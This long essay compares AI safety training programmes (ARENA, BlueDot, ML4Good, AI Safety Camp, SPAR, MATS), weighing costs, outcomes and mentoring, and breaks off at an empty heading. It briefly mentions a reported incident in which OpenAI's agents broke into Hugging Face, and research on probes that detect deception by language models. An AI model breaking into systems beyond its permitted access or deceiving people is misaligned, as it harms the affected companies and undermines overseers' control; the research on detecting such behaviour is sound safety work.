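Results from the 2022 course are much weaker evidence about a participant in 2026. The 2022 course reached people who had sought out an obscure subject when there were few other ways to learn about it. A course that takes 10,000 people a year will have more participants who are merely curious, and the serious ones have many other programmes to choose from.

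### The claim that 25% find "impactful roles"

BlueDot now advertises a different result: "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." It doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure covers, which courses they took, or how it learned what they did next.

Each of these omissions could change the figure a great deal. An impactful role might be a permanent job at the UK AI Security Institute, a place on a fellowship, an unpaid project or a biosecurity post. "Graduates" presumably excludes people who dropped out. If 1,000 people started a course, 600 finished and 150 found roles, BlueDot could truthfully say that 25% of its graduates had succeeded, even though only 15% of the people who started had found roles. The figure might also include people who were about to change jobs anyway, like the 85 who had already made up their minds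 in 2022.

The claim can't apply to all of BlueDot's alumni if an impactful role means a full-time job in AI safety. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500, and 80,000 Hours put the number of alumni in such jobs at nearly 1,000. It could still be true of recent courses, or under a broader definition of an impactful role. Without knowing which, an applicant can't use the claim to estimate her chances, and a funder can't compare it with the 36% from 2022, which covered about two years and everyone who received an offer.

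### ARENA's five weeks

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the engineering skills that safety research needs to people who can already program. Each cohort of about 30 participants works full time at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several safety organizations share. Participants program in pairs, with help from teaching assistants. Every evening they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their answers to choose partners they work well with.

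ARENA's eighth cohort ran from May 25 to June 26, 2026. Of the 27 people who started, 26 finished. ARENA received 571 applications, up from about 370 for the previous round, and made between 30 and 35 offers. Applicants took a coding test and then an interview. ARENA also tried to judge whether they would go into safety rather than general AI development, since the course would prepare them for either. It advertises mainly where people already know about AI safety.

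The first week is an optional review of neural networks. Participants learn PyTorch, the standard software library for building them, and study how training adjusts a network to reduce its errors. One participant who spent a day building GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch felt they had learned months' worth of material in a few hours.

The second week covers transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and how to study what happens inside them. Participants build a small transformer and reproduce published findings. In one exercise they look for induction heads, parts of a model that detect when a sequence has appeared before and predict that it will continue the same way. They also train linear probes, simple classifiers that test whether a model's internal state contains particular information.

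The third week is about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Participants write two standard algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates how much reward each action will lead to. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the model's behaviour in small steps so that one bad update doesn't ruin the model. Participants then apply reinforcement learning to a language model, using human preferences as the reward, one of the main ways companies make their models behave as intended.

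In the fourth week, participants write evaluations. They start from a threat, such as a model helping with a cyberattack, and work out what capabilities a model would need to carry it out. They use a language model to generate test questions, and build tests in which a model acts as an agent, using tools over many steps. They work with Inspect, software from the UK AI Security Institute.

Participants spend the last week on a project of their own. ARENA also uses that week for careers talks and conversations with alumni who now work in the field. Even with the hackathon ARENA added in 2026, this leaves only a few days for research, and several participants wanted the project to be longer.

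### What ARENA's participants gain

ARENA measures learning by asking participants to rate themselves out of 10 at the beginning and end of the course. ARENA's reports give the following averages for its two 2026 cohorts.

| Skill | January cohort: before | After | Summer cohort: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
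| Evaluations | 4.5 | 7.9 | 3.7 | 7.3 |
| Building a DQN agent | 6.1 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| Building a PPO agent | 5.5 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 |

Participants very probably learned something from five weeks of full-time practice, and their ratings for building a particular thing are fairly believable because they had just built it. The general ratings are harder to interpret, because a person who learns how much there is to know about interpretability may lower her opinion of what she knew before, or of what she knows now. ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been. In the summer, most thought the ratings were about right, but a sizeable minority believed they had underestimated themselves, which would make the true gain smaller. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so it could measure the gain better by setting a comparable test on the last day.

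The summer participants guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 9.6 weeks, so on average the course saved them less than five. One of them thought the structure and motivation of the course mattered more than the speed, because without them the learning might never have happened. That seems right for many people, since plenty of engineers intend to spend ten weeks teaching themselves reinforcement learning but never do.

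The evidence on jobs is weaker. Six participants had full-time AI safety jobs lined up when the summer course ended, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were being considered for jobs, two of them as a direct result of attending ARENA. Eight were applying and five planned to. At the end of the January course, nobody had a new full-time job, four people were being considered for one, and almost everyone else was applying or planned to.

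Both reports rely mainly on surveys from the first and last days of a course, which are too early to show who will be hired. ARENA (2025) reports that alumni have become engineers at Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and have gone on to fellowships such as MATS, but it gives no numbers for either. It is also getting harder to tell what they would have done otherwise. In the summer cohort, 12 of the 26 participants had or were studying for doctorates, and eight were already in AI safety work or fellowships. Such people probably learn quickly and use what they learn, but many would have stayed in the field without ARENA.

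### ML4Good and its impact assessment

ML4Good runs shorter camps for people who are less sure what they want to do. It began in 2022 and settled on bootcamps after trying several ways of getting people to commit to AI safety. At first its participants were mainly master's and doctoral students, but more now come from industry. The camps are residential, last eight days and are free for participants, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. Applicants fill in a form and have a 15-minute interview, which helps staff judge motivation now that so many people write applications with a language model. Those who get in do 10 to 20 hours of preparation.

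*ML4Good (AI Safety Bootcamp)*, a participant's account of a UK camp in September 2024, recommends the camp to anyone from complete newcomers to people who can't decide what to focus on. The participant thought it would disappoint someone who wanted to master one technical area, for whom ARENA would be a better fit.

In September 2026, after an outside audit of 17 training programmes criticized how little they measured, ML4Good published an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives the response rate to ML4Good's alumni survey and estimates the outcomes of people who didn't answer. This matters because people with a new job are more likely to reply. Suppose that 100 of 250 alumni answer and 40 of those have AI safety jobs. A programme that reports only a 40% success rate is assuming that the other 150 did equally well. If none of them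 found such a job, the rate is 16%.

The assessment also gives the full cost of each outcome, which includes running the organization as well as beds and meals. Programmes often prefer to quote the marginal cost, which is the cost of adding one more participant. ARENA, for instance, has called its marginal cost low because it pays for travel and accommodation but not stipends. The marginal cost helps a funder decide whether a cohort should have 30 people or 35, but a funder needs the full cost to decide whether the programme should exist.

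ML4Good chose its measures of success before it surveyed alumni, so it couldn't pick whichever one came out best. But it chose them after the camps, when its staff must already have known how some alumni were doing. The survey's biggest weakness is that it had no comparison group. ML4Good can estimate how many alumni work in AI safety and what each one cost, but not how many would be working in the field anyway. It hopes to follow rejected applicants as well, starting with the next cohort.

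Cost per outcome also treats every career as equally valuable. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants, including for ML4Good, says that a camp for 15 people is run mostly for the best three, who often matter more than the other 12 combined. If so, a camp could have poor average results and still be well worth its cost, or it could place many people but miss the few who mattered most.

### The Global Challenges Project workshops

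The Global Challenges Project is a series of short workshops for people who might move into AI safety or biosecurity. Kairos took it over in early 2026 and expected to run six workshops between June and November, with about 30 people at each. Kairos also plans workshops for mid-career professionals and more specialized audiences.

Kairos considers short workshops among the most effective ways to develop talent in AI safety, and knows of nothing better for people who have encountered the field but don't yet work in it full time. This is plausible. Someone may have accepted the arguments two years ago but stayed in her old job because it never seemed like the right time to leave. A few days with people who have made the change could give her a plan, a deadline, and someone to call if the move goes badly.

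Kairos offers little evidence for this ranking. It formed this view while taking over the workshops, and its announcement gives no outcome figures for them. It has traced roughly 80 people to full-time jobs, but that count covers all its programmes, and few of the 80 can have attended the workshops under its management, which began only in early 2026. Kairos also surveys participants before and after its programmes, which can show that they left more determined than they arrived, but that determination often fades after a good weekend.

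People on the verge of changing careers are the most likely to do it without help. If a workshop selects them well, many of its participants will change careers even if the workshop has no effect. Kairos is in a good position to test whether its workshop has an effect, because it has more strong applicants than places. It could offer half of a group of equally promising applicants a place in June and the other half a place in November, then compare how many in each half had changed jobs by October. Everyone in the group would be offered a place, though half would wait five months longer.

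### Cost and teaching time

The published figures allow only a rough comparison of costs. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) reports a grant of £817,200 to ARENA. ARENA's reports list 28, 27 and 29 participants in its fifth, sixth and seventh cohorts. If the whole grant went to those three cohorts and they had no other funding, each participant cost about £9,700. Good Ventures lists £709,496 over two years for ML4Good. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre whose teaching materials ML4Good uses, says that ML4Good teaches about 250 people a year. On the same assumption, each of them cost about £1,400.

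| Programme | Length | Size | Rough cost per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's 2022 course | Part-time | 342 offers | £440 |
| ML4Good | 8 days, residential | About 250 people a year | £1,400 |
| ARENA | 4 to 5 weeks, full time | 26 to 29 per cohort | £9,700 |
| Global Challenges Project | Short workshops | About 30 per workshop | No estimate |

The figures for ARENA and ML4Good are too low if other funders paid part of the costs, and too high if the grants also paid for other work. Much of the gap between the two arises because ARENA teaches for about three times as many days and has to house people in London for five weeks.

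Teaching time per person differs in a similar way. If a BlueDot course includes 12 hours of discussion in groups of six, each participant's share of the facilitator's time is two hours. If ARENA has two teaching assistants in the room for seven hours a day over 25 days, each of 26 participants gets about 13 hours. Both calculations rest on guesses about staffing, but the gap is large enough to remain even if those guesses are well off. A fellow who saw a mentor for an hour a week would need three months to get as much time as an ARENA participant. All of the fellow's hours would be about her own project, though, while most of ARENA's teaching is about exercises with known solutions.

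ARENA's higher cost could still be worth paying if the course changes people's careers. At £9,700 a place, if one participant in five became a safety engineer who would otherwise have stayed in another career, the cost would be less than £50,000 per engineer, which would be cheap. If the course only saved participants five weeks of private study, it would be very expensive, at roughly £2,000 a week. The estimate above from BlueDot's 2022 figures is lower still, at £7,500 for each extra person in the field, but it excludes the cost of any bootcamp or fellowship those people took afterwards.

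## Part-time research projects at AI Safety Camp and SPAR

ARENA's participants get only a few days for a project of their own. AI Safety Camp and SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, offer about three months. Both are online and part-time, so participants can continue their degree or job without moving to London or San Francisco. Neither programme needs to provide housing, and most participants are unpaid.

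The two programmes differ mainly in who leads the projects. SPAR recruits mentors with a fair amount of research experience. AI Safety Camp will let someone one year into a doctorate run a team if the idea is sensible. Tristan Williams, who led a camp project, doubts that he had enough experience to lead one at SPAR. In a comment on a funding appeal by AI Safety Camp, he says the organizers judged his application largely on the idea.

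### How a camp project starts

AI Safety Camp has run since 2018. The early camps met in person, and the programme moved online when the pandemic began. The eleventh edition ran from January to April 2026.

Work on it started the previous autumn. AI Safety Camp asked people who wanted to lead a project to send a proposal by the end of September. It promised each applicant at least one call with an organizer, who would suggest changes, and said it would judge only the revised proposal. The organizers wanted to know how the project would make the world safer if it succeeded, and whether a remote team could finish it in three months. They reject any project they think would advance AI capabilities more than safety.

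At AI Safety Camp, leads of research projects need some research experience, but a previous safety programme or an internship at a safety organization is enough. The camp advertises the accepted projects, newcomers apply to join them, and each lead picks a team. Leads must work at least 10 hours a week. The 2024 camp asked other team members to work at least five, including a weekly meeting.

AI Safety Camp reports that, for the 2026 camp, the organizer in charge of research projects gave feedback on 31 proposals and accepted 19. The number of projects on stopping or pausing AI doubled to 10. The programme was very mixed. AI Safety Camp (2025) lists projects on when simple classifiers fail to spot a model's bad behaviour and on how to design a market in permits for large training runs. It also lists a new YouTube channel and a recruitment drive for Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent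 worldwide ban on superintelligence.

Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and later returned as a project lead, would like the camp to reject more proposals. He thinks newcomers can't yet tell which research directions are worth their time, and that a strong case for each project would help them learn. Linda Linsefors, then one of the organizers, answered that every project already needs a plausible case. They disagree about how strong that case should be. A stricter standard would spare some newcomers three months on a weak idea, but it would also exclude leads like Williams, two of whose team members later made AI safety their main focus.

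### What the teams produce

According to AI Safety Camp, one of its 2025 teams, a group of four, used linear probes, the classifiers that ARENA teaches, to detect deception by language models. The team found that probes did roughly as well as asking another language model to judge, and it submitted a paper to a workshop after about six weeks. Another team found that some models rely surprisingly heavily on punctuation marks when they process text, and submitted its paper to AAAI, a large AI conference.

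Other projects were less conclusive. A team of 23 studied how models predict the next number in a series and had only intermediate results when the camp ended. Another team investigated the errors made by a common interpretability tool, got stuck on one of its methods and proposed an experiment for someone else to try. Such setbacks are normal in research, and a newcomer learns something from a failed experiment, but they leave many participants without a paper to show an employer.

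Supervision varied just as much. Abram Demski, an established alignment researcher, gave a weekly lecture and met one-on-one with each of his four students almost every week, which is as much individual attention as some full-time fellows get. Two of the students became co-authors of his paper. Participants can't expect the same supervision from a lead who is only a year ahead of them.

AI Safety Camp reports that, over the longer term, its alumni have taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organizations, and that projects begun at the camp have raised $1.4 million. About 65% of that money went to two projects, one on policy for high-risk AI ($594,000) and one on whether AGI is inherently unsafe ($305,000). Remmelt Ellen, who helps run the camp, leads the work funded by the $305,000, so that sum is weak evidence of what the camp does for newcomers.

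The organizers don't regard all 43 jobs as successes, because they consider positions at OpenAI harmful on balance and are seriously worried about those at other companies building AGI. Most programmes would count a safety job at OpenAI among their top achievements. Donors who share the organizers' view should subtract such jobs from the total. Others may question how strongly the camp would encourage participants to apply for them.

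### The outside assessment

The audit that prompted ML4Good to publish its figures covered 17 programmes and found that only AI Safety Camp had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. AI Safety Camp runs on much less money than some of the others.

AI Safety Camp hired Arb Research, a research consultancy, and in early 2024 announced a preliminary result that the programme produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it received. Even $30,000 would be cheap, because a single ARENA place costs about £9,700 on the rough estimate above, and most people who take one were already heading for the field.

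The assessment warns, however, that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so those who start doing research after it might have done so anyway. If half of them would have become researchers without the camp, the cost of each extra researcher doubles to between $24,000 and $60,000. If nine in ten would have, the cost is $120,000 to $300,000, and a fellowship might be better value.

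Two AI Safety Camp alumni founded Arb Research, the firm that assessed the camp, and the camp lists it among the organizations that grew out of conversations there. The founders had good reason to think well of the programme. Still, the assessment includes the strongest objection to its own headline figure, which a firm that wanted to flatter its client could have left out.

A figure of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher implies that the camp produces few of them. The 2024 camp had 130 participants in 26 projects, or five per team. The 2025 camp had 32 projects and raised about $103,000, so with teams of the same size it would have had 160 participants at about $640 each. That money would produce roughly three to nine new researchers, or 2% to 5% of participants. Most of the others would have been researchers already, gone back to their previous plans or needed further training. The camp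 could still be good value, but only because it costs so little.

Several participants believe the camp changed their careers. Marcel Mir joined soon after a law degree and worked on a tool to help AI developers comply with European rules on copyright and training data. He says it was his way into AI governance, and he was about to start a job in Brussels when he wrote. Ariel Gil guesses that without the camp he would have found a full-time job in the field at least a year later. Both were supporting the camp's appeal for money, so they are not a random sample. Gil's estimate is still useful because it is specific. A year's head start is a real benefit, but a much smaller one than if he owed the camp his whole career in the field.

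### Paying for the camp

AI Safety Camp has been short of money for most of its history. In 2021 it received $85,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on catastrophic risks. By the time it was raising money for a tenth edition, the camp had frozen a year's salary for three staff, and its operations coordinator had left. It then raised $103,000, including $65,500 from donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. The rest came from other private donors and from people who make small grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

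In their next appeal, the organizers offered to run 25 projects with as little as $40,000 in new funding, plus a surplus of about $21,000 from earlier camps. This would pay two organizers $30,500 each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund later agreed to match donations up to $110,000. In a later appeal, for the 2027 camp, AI Safety Camp said that $50,000 of the match remained, which suggests that donors had given about $60,000. It put the basic cost of that camp at $126,000, including up to $1,000 per project for software and computing.

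People disagree about why AI Safety Camp struggles to raise money even though it is well liked. Open Philanthropy evaluated it and decided not to fund it. Some people blamed the organizers' involvement in Stop AI protests, but the head of Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team denied that this was a factor. A former participant gave two other reasons. The camp combines technical research with campaigning, so a donor who likes one has to help pay for the other. Its weaker projects may also put off experienced researchers who would otherwise lead a project there. Linsefors replied that the camp isn't trying to attract well-known researchers, who can find collaborators elsewhere, and exists to start projects that would not otherwise happen.

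The same former participant thought the camp should stop paying stipends. They can be by far its biggest expense. In a $313,000 budget for the tenth edition, AI Safety Camp set aside $185,000 for them. SPAR has no trouble filling its places without paying mentees, so the critic is probably right that the camp could too. But people who need paid work would find it harder to take part. Leong says his stipend eased his worries about money and let him concentrate on the research. The camp has mostly done what the critic suggested. When it invited proposals for 2026, it had no money for stipends, and it said that any it found would go to people in low-income countries.

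### SPAR's growth

SPAR also began with volunteers. An early SPAR web page, *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*, describes a project programme that groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford organized for students. Kairos took over the programme for the spring 2025 round, as SPAR (2024) announced.

A mentor proposes a project, lists the skills it needs and chooses the mentees. SPAR advertises it, handles the paperwork and can help screen applicants. Mentees work between 5 and 20 hours a week for three months, and many teams continue afterwards. Each round ends with a Demo Day, where SPAR says leading safety organizations look at the results. In 2025 SPAR told mentees to assume they would not be paid. It did not require previous research experience, though individual mentors might.

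The programme grew very quickly under Kairos.

| Round | Projects | Applications | Mentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 46 | | |
| Autumn 2025 | 80 | | 309 |
| Spring 2026 | Over 130 | 2,400 | |
| Autumn 2026 | | 6,000 | Well over 500 expected |

The first project count comes from SPAR's call for mentees, and the autumn 2025 figures come from a profile of Kairos. According to the profile, the mentees lived in 55 countries. For spring 2026, SPAR offered about 58 projects on alignment, evaluations and control, about 45 on policy, and fewer on subjects such as biosecurity and the welfare of AI systems.

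### The 6,000 applications

If SPAR accepts 500 of 6,000 applicants, its acceptance rate will be about 8%. The final rate could be higher. SPAR (2025) expected to take over 200 mentees that year, and it took 309. If Kairos's estimate of 500 is too low by the same proportion, SPAR will take about 770 people, or 13%.

The 6,000 applications may not have come from 6,000 people. SPAR encourages people to apply to many projects, and mentors consider each application separately. In autumn 2025 one project drew 249 applications and another drew five. If Kairos counted every application to every project, the 2,400 in spring 2026 would average only about 18 for each of the 130 projects. That seems low for such a popular programme, so Kairos is probably counting people. If it isn't, and the average person applied to three projects, there were 2,000 applicants in the autumn and at least a quarter of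 them will get in.

If these figures count people, SPAR has become much more selective in six months. Each project had about four mentees in autumn 2025. If that was still true in the spring, 130 projects had room for about 500 people, or 21% of the 2,400 who applied. There are now two and a half times as many applicants, but the number of places has probably grown much less.

According to Kairos, many applicants said that recent events had drawn them to AI safety. They mentioned Claude Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kairos also finds that far more people now readily understand the worry that humans could lose control of AI. In 2022 student groups had to explain why anyone should care about AI safety, but by 2026 people were learning some of the reasons from the news.

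Kairos adds that a lot more of the applications now seem weak. The number of strong ones has also risen, though more slowly, so it can still be harder for a strong applicant to get in. Suppose, for illustration, that 600 of the 2,400 spring applicants and 1,200 of the 6,000 autumn applicants were strong. The strong share falls from 25% to 20%, but if SPAR fills 500 places each time with strong applicants, it turns away 100 of them in the spring and 700 in the autumn.

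Reading 6,000 applications at ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work. Kairos says the surge has forced it to get better at automating its screening. SPAR's appeal to newcomers has been that a mentor might take someone with no research record because of one well-argued paragraph. Automation is unavoidable at this scale, but it could easily filter out such an applicant before a mentor reads the paragraph.

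### Do newer mentors add capacity?

SPAR grew from 46 projects to over 130 in a year, too many for a few famous researchers to mentor. Its spring 2026 mentors included people from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but mentors don't need to work at such organizations. SPAR typically looks for the research experience of a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS graduate. According to an older version of its website from 2025, SPAR welcomed mentors with various levels of experience and adjusted how rigorous a proposal it expected from each.

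The best argument for using newer mentors is that their time is not yet in demand. If a senior researcher at DeepMind takes on a SPAR team, she may have to turn down a fellow somewhere else. A doctoral student in her fourth year probably supervises nobody, so her five hours a week add to the total supply of mentoring. She also learns to supervise and may be able to take a full-time fellow in two years. AI Safety Camp likewise says that it doesn't compete for scarce mentor time, because it looks for leads who could later become well-known researchers.

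However, a new mentor may pick a question that can't be answered in three months, or one that somebody answered last year. Georgia Tech's student group had similar problems when its organizers mentored projects. SPAR's mentors are mostly more experienced than those organizers, but they face the same kind of risk. A reference from a doctoral student also carries less weight with an employer than one from a researcher whose work the employer knows.

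SPAR says it did not lower its admission bar for mentors between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, when the number of projects rose by about half. But the bar is a minimum, so the average mentor could still have become less experienced. For example, if 40 of 80 mentors were well above the bar and 50 new mentors only just cleared it, the share well above it would fall from half to less than a third. Kairos has not said whether anything like this happened.

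A mentor's time matters as well as her experience. SPAR mentors can commit to between 2 and 10 hours a week. Split equally among four mentees, that gives each one about 7 to 33 hours over three months. By the estimate above, the low end is about half the time an ARENA participant gets from teaching assistants, and the high end is more than double it. A newer mentor who gives 10 hours a week might well help a beginner more than a famous one who gives two.

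Kairos says that conferences including NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most important in machine learning, have accepted SPAR research, that *TIME* has covered it, and that some mentees have received full-time job offers. These results show what SPAR's best projects can achieve, but not what happened to a typical project or whether the successful ones had senior mentors.

Kairos could find out by comparing projects under newer and more experienced mentors, but it would have to account for differences between their mentees. High-profile mentors usually attract the most applicants. A mentor who chose four people from 249 would probably get better results than one who chose four from five, even if she were the worse supervisor. To make the comparison fairer, Kairos could include only mentees whom several mentors wanted, and ask independent researchers to judge their work without knowing who had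 supervised it. Kairos should also count the projects that stop early, since poor supervision would probably show up there first.

Newer mentors have probably added capacity on balance. Most SPAR mentees would otherwise have no mentor, and a doctoral student near the end of their degree can teach a beginner how to run a clean experiment and write it up. The case for newer mentors is weaker when the mentee is already a good engineer and mainly needs to develop research taste, because the mentor may still be developing it too.

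Kairos seems to accept that newer mentors need more help. It has hired a new lead for SPAR and plans to use part of its recent grant to employ research managers, who will support newer or less experienced mentors. It also plans to spend more freely on computing and follow up better with mentees. Until now it has tried to keep the cost of each extra participant low, which let three people run a programme of this size alongside several others.

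A research manager can notice that a team has stopped meeting, help a mentor cut an overambitious plan and ask in week three what the project will have produced by week twelve. First-time mentors often need this kind of help, and giving it doesn't require deep knowledge of the subject. A manager is much less likely to spot that the whole experiment is based on a mistake. To catch such mistakes, a new mentor needs an occasional hour with a senior researcher, and each hour would help more people if the mentor supervised a team of four.

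If half the projects in a round of 130 have newer mentors and each manager looks after 15 of those projects, SPAR needs four or five managers, which Kairos can probably afford now that it is expanding. With only one or two, each manager would have more than 30 projects and could do little beyond checking that they were still active.

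## MATS, a selective fellowship built around mentors

MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks almost entirely on research, whereas SPAR mentees fit it around a degree or a job. MATS is a non-profit that brings people to Berkeley or London and gives them housing, a stipend and a computing budget. Each fellow works on a project under a mentor, often a safety researcher at a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Ryan Kidd, who co-founded MATS and runs it, calls it the largest AI safety research fellowship.

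### From one mentor to a hundred

MATS began in 2021 as a trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The initials then stood for ML Alignment Theory Scholars. According to SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, the program aimed to get more people working on alignment theory, and Hubinger, an alignment researcher, was the only mentor. As a final exercise, each participant explained and extended an existing piece of research, usually a post on an online forum for alignment researchers.

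Open Philanthropy contributed $195,000 to the first MATS cohort. The second received $1,008,127, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. For the third, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 to one non-profit that worked with MATS, and a second non-profit received $1,538,000 from Open Philanthropy. The fourth cohort received less from Open Philanthropy, with $428,942 through the first non-profit and $1,240,840 through the second.

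That makes about $6.5 million for four cohorts, which had about 157 alumni, judging by the response rate of a later survey. If nobody else contributed money, the program cost about $41,000 per alumnus. Kidd's recent estimate of $40,800 is almost the same, but it is a marginal cost and may leave out much of what MATS spends on staff and offices.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Main programme | Support per fellow |
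|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2021–22 | | 1 in the trial | 2 months | |
| Summer 2023 | | | 8 weeks | Stipend of $40 an hour |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 or 23 | 10 weeks | Stipend of $30 an hour, plus housing, office, travel and computing |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 10 to 12 weeks | About $40,800 for each additional fellow |
| Autumn 2026 | | | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month stipend and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel |

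The figures for 2023–24 come from Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who reviewed that winter's cohort for MATS. They give 20 mentors in their introduction but later name 23. They say that MATS cut the stipend to $30 an hour, about $4,800 a month, because many alumni would have come for less, and that this paid for about 18 more fellows. (MATS's alumni survey report gives $4,800 a month as the stipend for the previous summer, so one of the two reports must be wrong.)

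Since that winter, the number of fellows per cohort has roughly doubled and the number of mentors has more than quadrupled. Many of the 100 mentors in summer 2026 supervised projects jointly, so each fellow didn't necessarily get much more mentoring time. The autumn 2026 cohort is MATS's first in that season, part of what it describes as a move to three fellowships a year. An autumn fellow's stipend and computing budget total about $30,000 over ten weeks, most of it for computing.

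### Choosing mentors, then fellows

MATS chooses its mentors first. In 2023, researchers who wanted to mentor applied through a form, and the executives considered how much each person's research was likely to reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, how experienced the person was, and what they would do without MATS. The executives also looked at the mentors as a group. Rocket and colleagues put the field at about 500 technical researchers, so a cohort of 60 could noticeably change what the field worked on. Interpretability featured in 52% of the cohort's final presentations, and MATS planned to reduce its share next time.

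Money was short that winter, and most mentors got fewer fellows than they had asked for. MATS tried to work out where one more fellow would be most valuable. An experienced mentor might get four fellows before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow could be more valuable than an experienced mentor's eighth.

Applicants to MATS now start by applying to broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory, policy or biosecurity. Those who get through can apply to streams within a track. Each stream has one or more mentors and a shared research agenda, and MATS compares this step to applying to doctoral supervisors. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's data, summer 2026 was the first cohort with a central review of applications, but the streams still ranked their own candidates.

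Streams match fellows to projects in different ways. In the largest, researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere present dozens of project ideas at the start. Fellows spend about a week trying some out and then submit their preferences. Whoever proposed a project becomes its main mentor. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, tests people before admitting them. In late 2023 he trained 30 people remotely for about a month, which ended with a research sprint in pairs, and 10 of them joined the main programme.

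### Supervision, plans and presentations

MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor. In winter 2023–24, fellows reported a median of two hours of communication a week and an average of three. Over the ten weeks, that comes to 20 to 30 hours, well above the roughly 13 hours an ARENA participant gets from teaching assistants and towards the top of SPAR's range of 7 to 33. But a fellow who got only the minimum hour a week would have less of a mentor's time than many SPAR mentees. Each week, Abram Demski offers his MATS fellows an hour each and a two-hour group meeting, which is similar to what he gave his AI Safety Camp team.

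Halfway through the fellowship, each fellow in that winter's cohort had to submit a research plan explaining which risk the project addressed, how the research could reduce it, and what the fellow would do next. Ten MATS alumni marked the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. MATS had modelled the assignment on the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which also supported AI Safety Camp. Of the 42 fellows who then applied to the fund to continue their work, 30 received funding.

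The programme ended with two days of ten-minute talks. The audience gave them an average mark of 86 out of 100, although much of the audience was other fellows, alumni and staff. By 2026 MATS had replaced the talks with posters.

### Research managers

MATS used to offer fellows optional sessions on planning and productivity. In autumn 2023, it tried having a staff member meet weekly with each fellow working under one mentor, Ethan Perez. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power it needed, and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez. Perez received a summary and found it so useful that MATS offered research managers to most of its mentors the following winter.

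Research managers are valuable partly because fellows will tell them things they won't tell a mentor. The mentor helps decide who stays on after the main programme and may also advise grantmakers, so a struggling fellow has reason to hide it. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a research manager said the fellows would prefer them.

Rocket and colleagues asked fellows and mentors how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as the research management they received. The median answer was $1,000 for fellows and $3,000 for mentors, and the answers added up to about $184,000. If a manager cost MATS $30,000 for ten weeks, which is a guess, that total would pay for six. Such questions are hard to answer, and the respondents had just spent ten weeks with friendly staff, which may have raised their estimates. A more modest finding is that the median fellow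 and the median mentor each thought they had accomplished 10% more with research management.

Some people got little from research management. An experienced researcher who worked alone didn't need help staying on track, and 40% of the mentors who had a research manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience.

MATS now lists at least 26 research managers. Many have doctorates, but one was an actuary, another was an American diplomat, and a third was a data analyst for a baseball team before taking courses at BlueDot Impact and AI Safety Camp. For a cohort of 120, that is about one manager for every five fellows, although they also support people who have stayed on from earlier cohorts. SPAR has more than 500 mentees and could not offer them similar support without giving up its low cost per person.

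### The extension

Fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months with funding and less supervision. The decision takes into account a mentor's endorsement and reviews of the fellow's plan and poster by people who don't know whose work they are reading. According to MATS (2026), about 75% of fellows continue, and the extension makes up about 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme.

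It's unclear from Kidd's appeal whether the $40,800 includes the extension. If it doesn't, six more months at $5,000 a month would add $30,000 in stipends alone.

### Mentors as the main clients

MATS doesn't pay its mentors. In a September 2026 discussion of how training programmes measure their results, Kidd described the mentors as MATS's main client, ahead of the fellows. He thinks that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and that the best mentors want to work only with the best applicants.

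Mentors mainly give up time they would spend on their own research. In winter 2023–24, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more fellow would come partly out of their own projects. In return, they get research help and practice at supervising. One mentor expected to take two or three interns the following summer and thought they might have felt confident taking only one or two without MATS. But far fewer mentors than expected found that MATS had advanced their own research agenda, probably because first-time mentors had hoped for too much from ten weeks, and those who are disappointed can decline to mentor again.

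This limits whom MATS can admit. MATS helps mentors compare applicants but can't make a mentor accept someone, and it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. A good applicant whose interests match no mentor's may therefore be rejected. MATS can correct for this only indirectly, by choosing some mentors whose work differs from the rest, which Kidd says it does every round.

It also limits how MATS can test whether it works. The most convincing test would be a lottery. If 240 applicants were good enough for 120 places, MATS could draw names at random and, a few years later, compare the people it admitted with those it didn't. Kidd objects that mentors would have to work with people they hadn't chosen, and that even slightly weaker fellows would waste the best mentors' time when powerful AI may be only a few years away. The results would also arrive late, since he expects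 the programme's most important effects to take 6 to 18 months to appear.

This is a good argument against a lottery for a whole cohort, but not against every experiment. A mentor who can't choose between two applicants for one remaining place could toss a coin and be content with either. Looking up what happened to past near-miss applicants would require nothing from mentors, and MATS has kept application data from at least five cohorts.

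### The 2024 alumni survey

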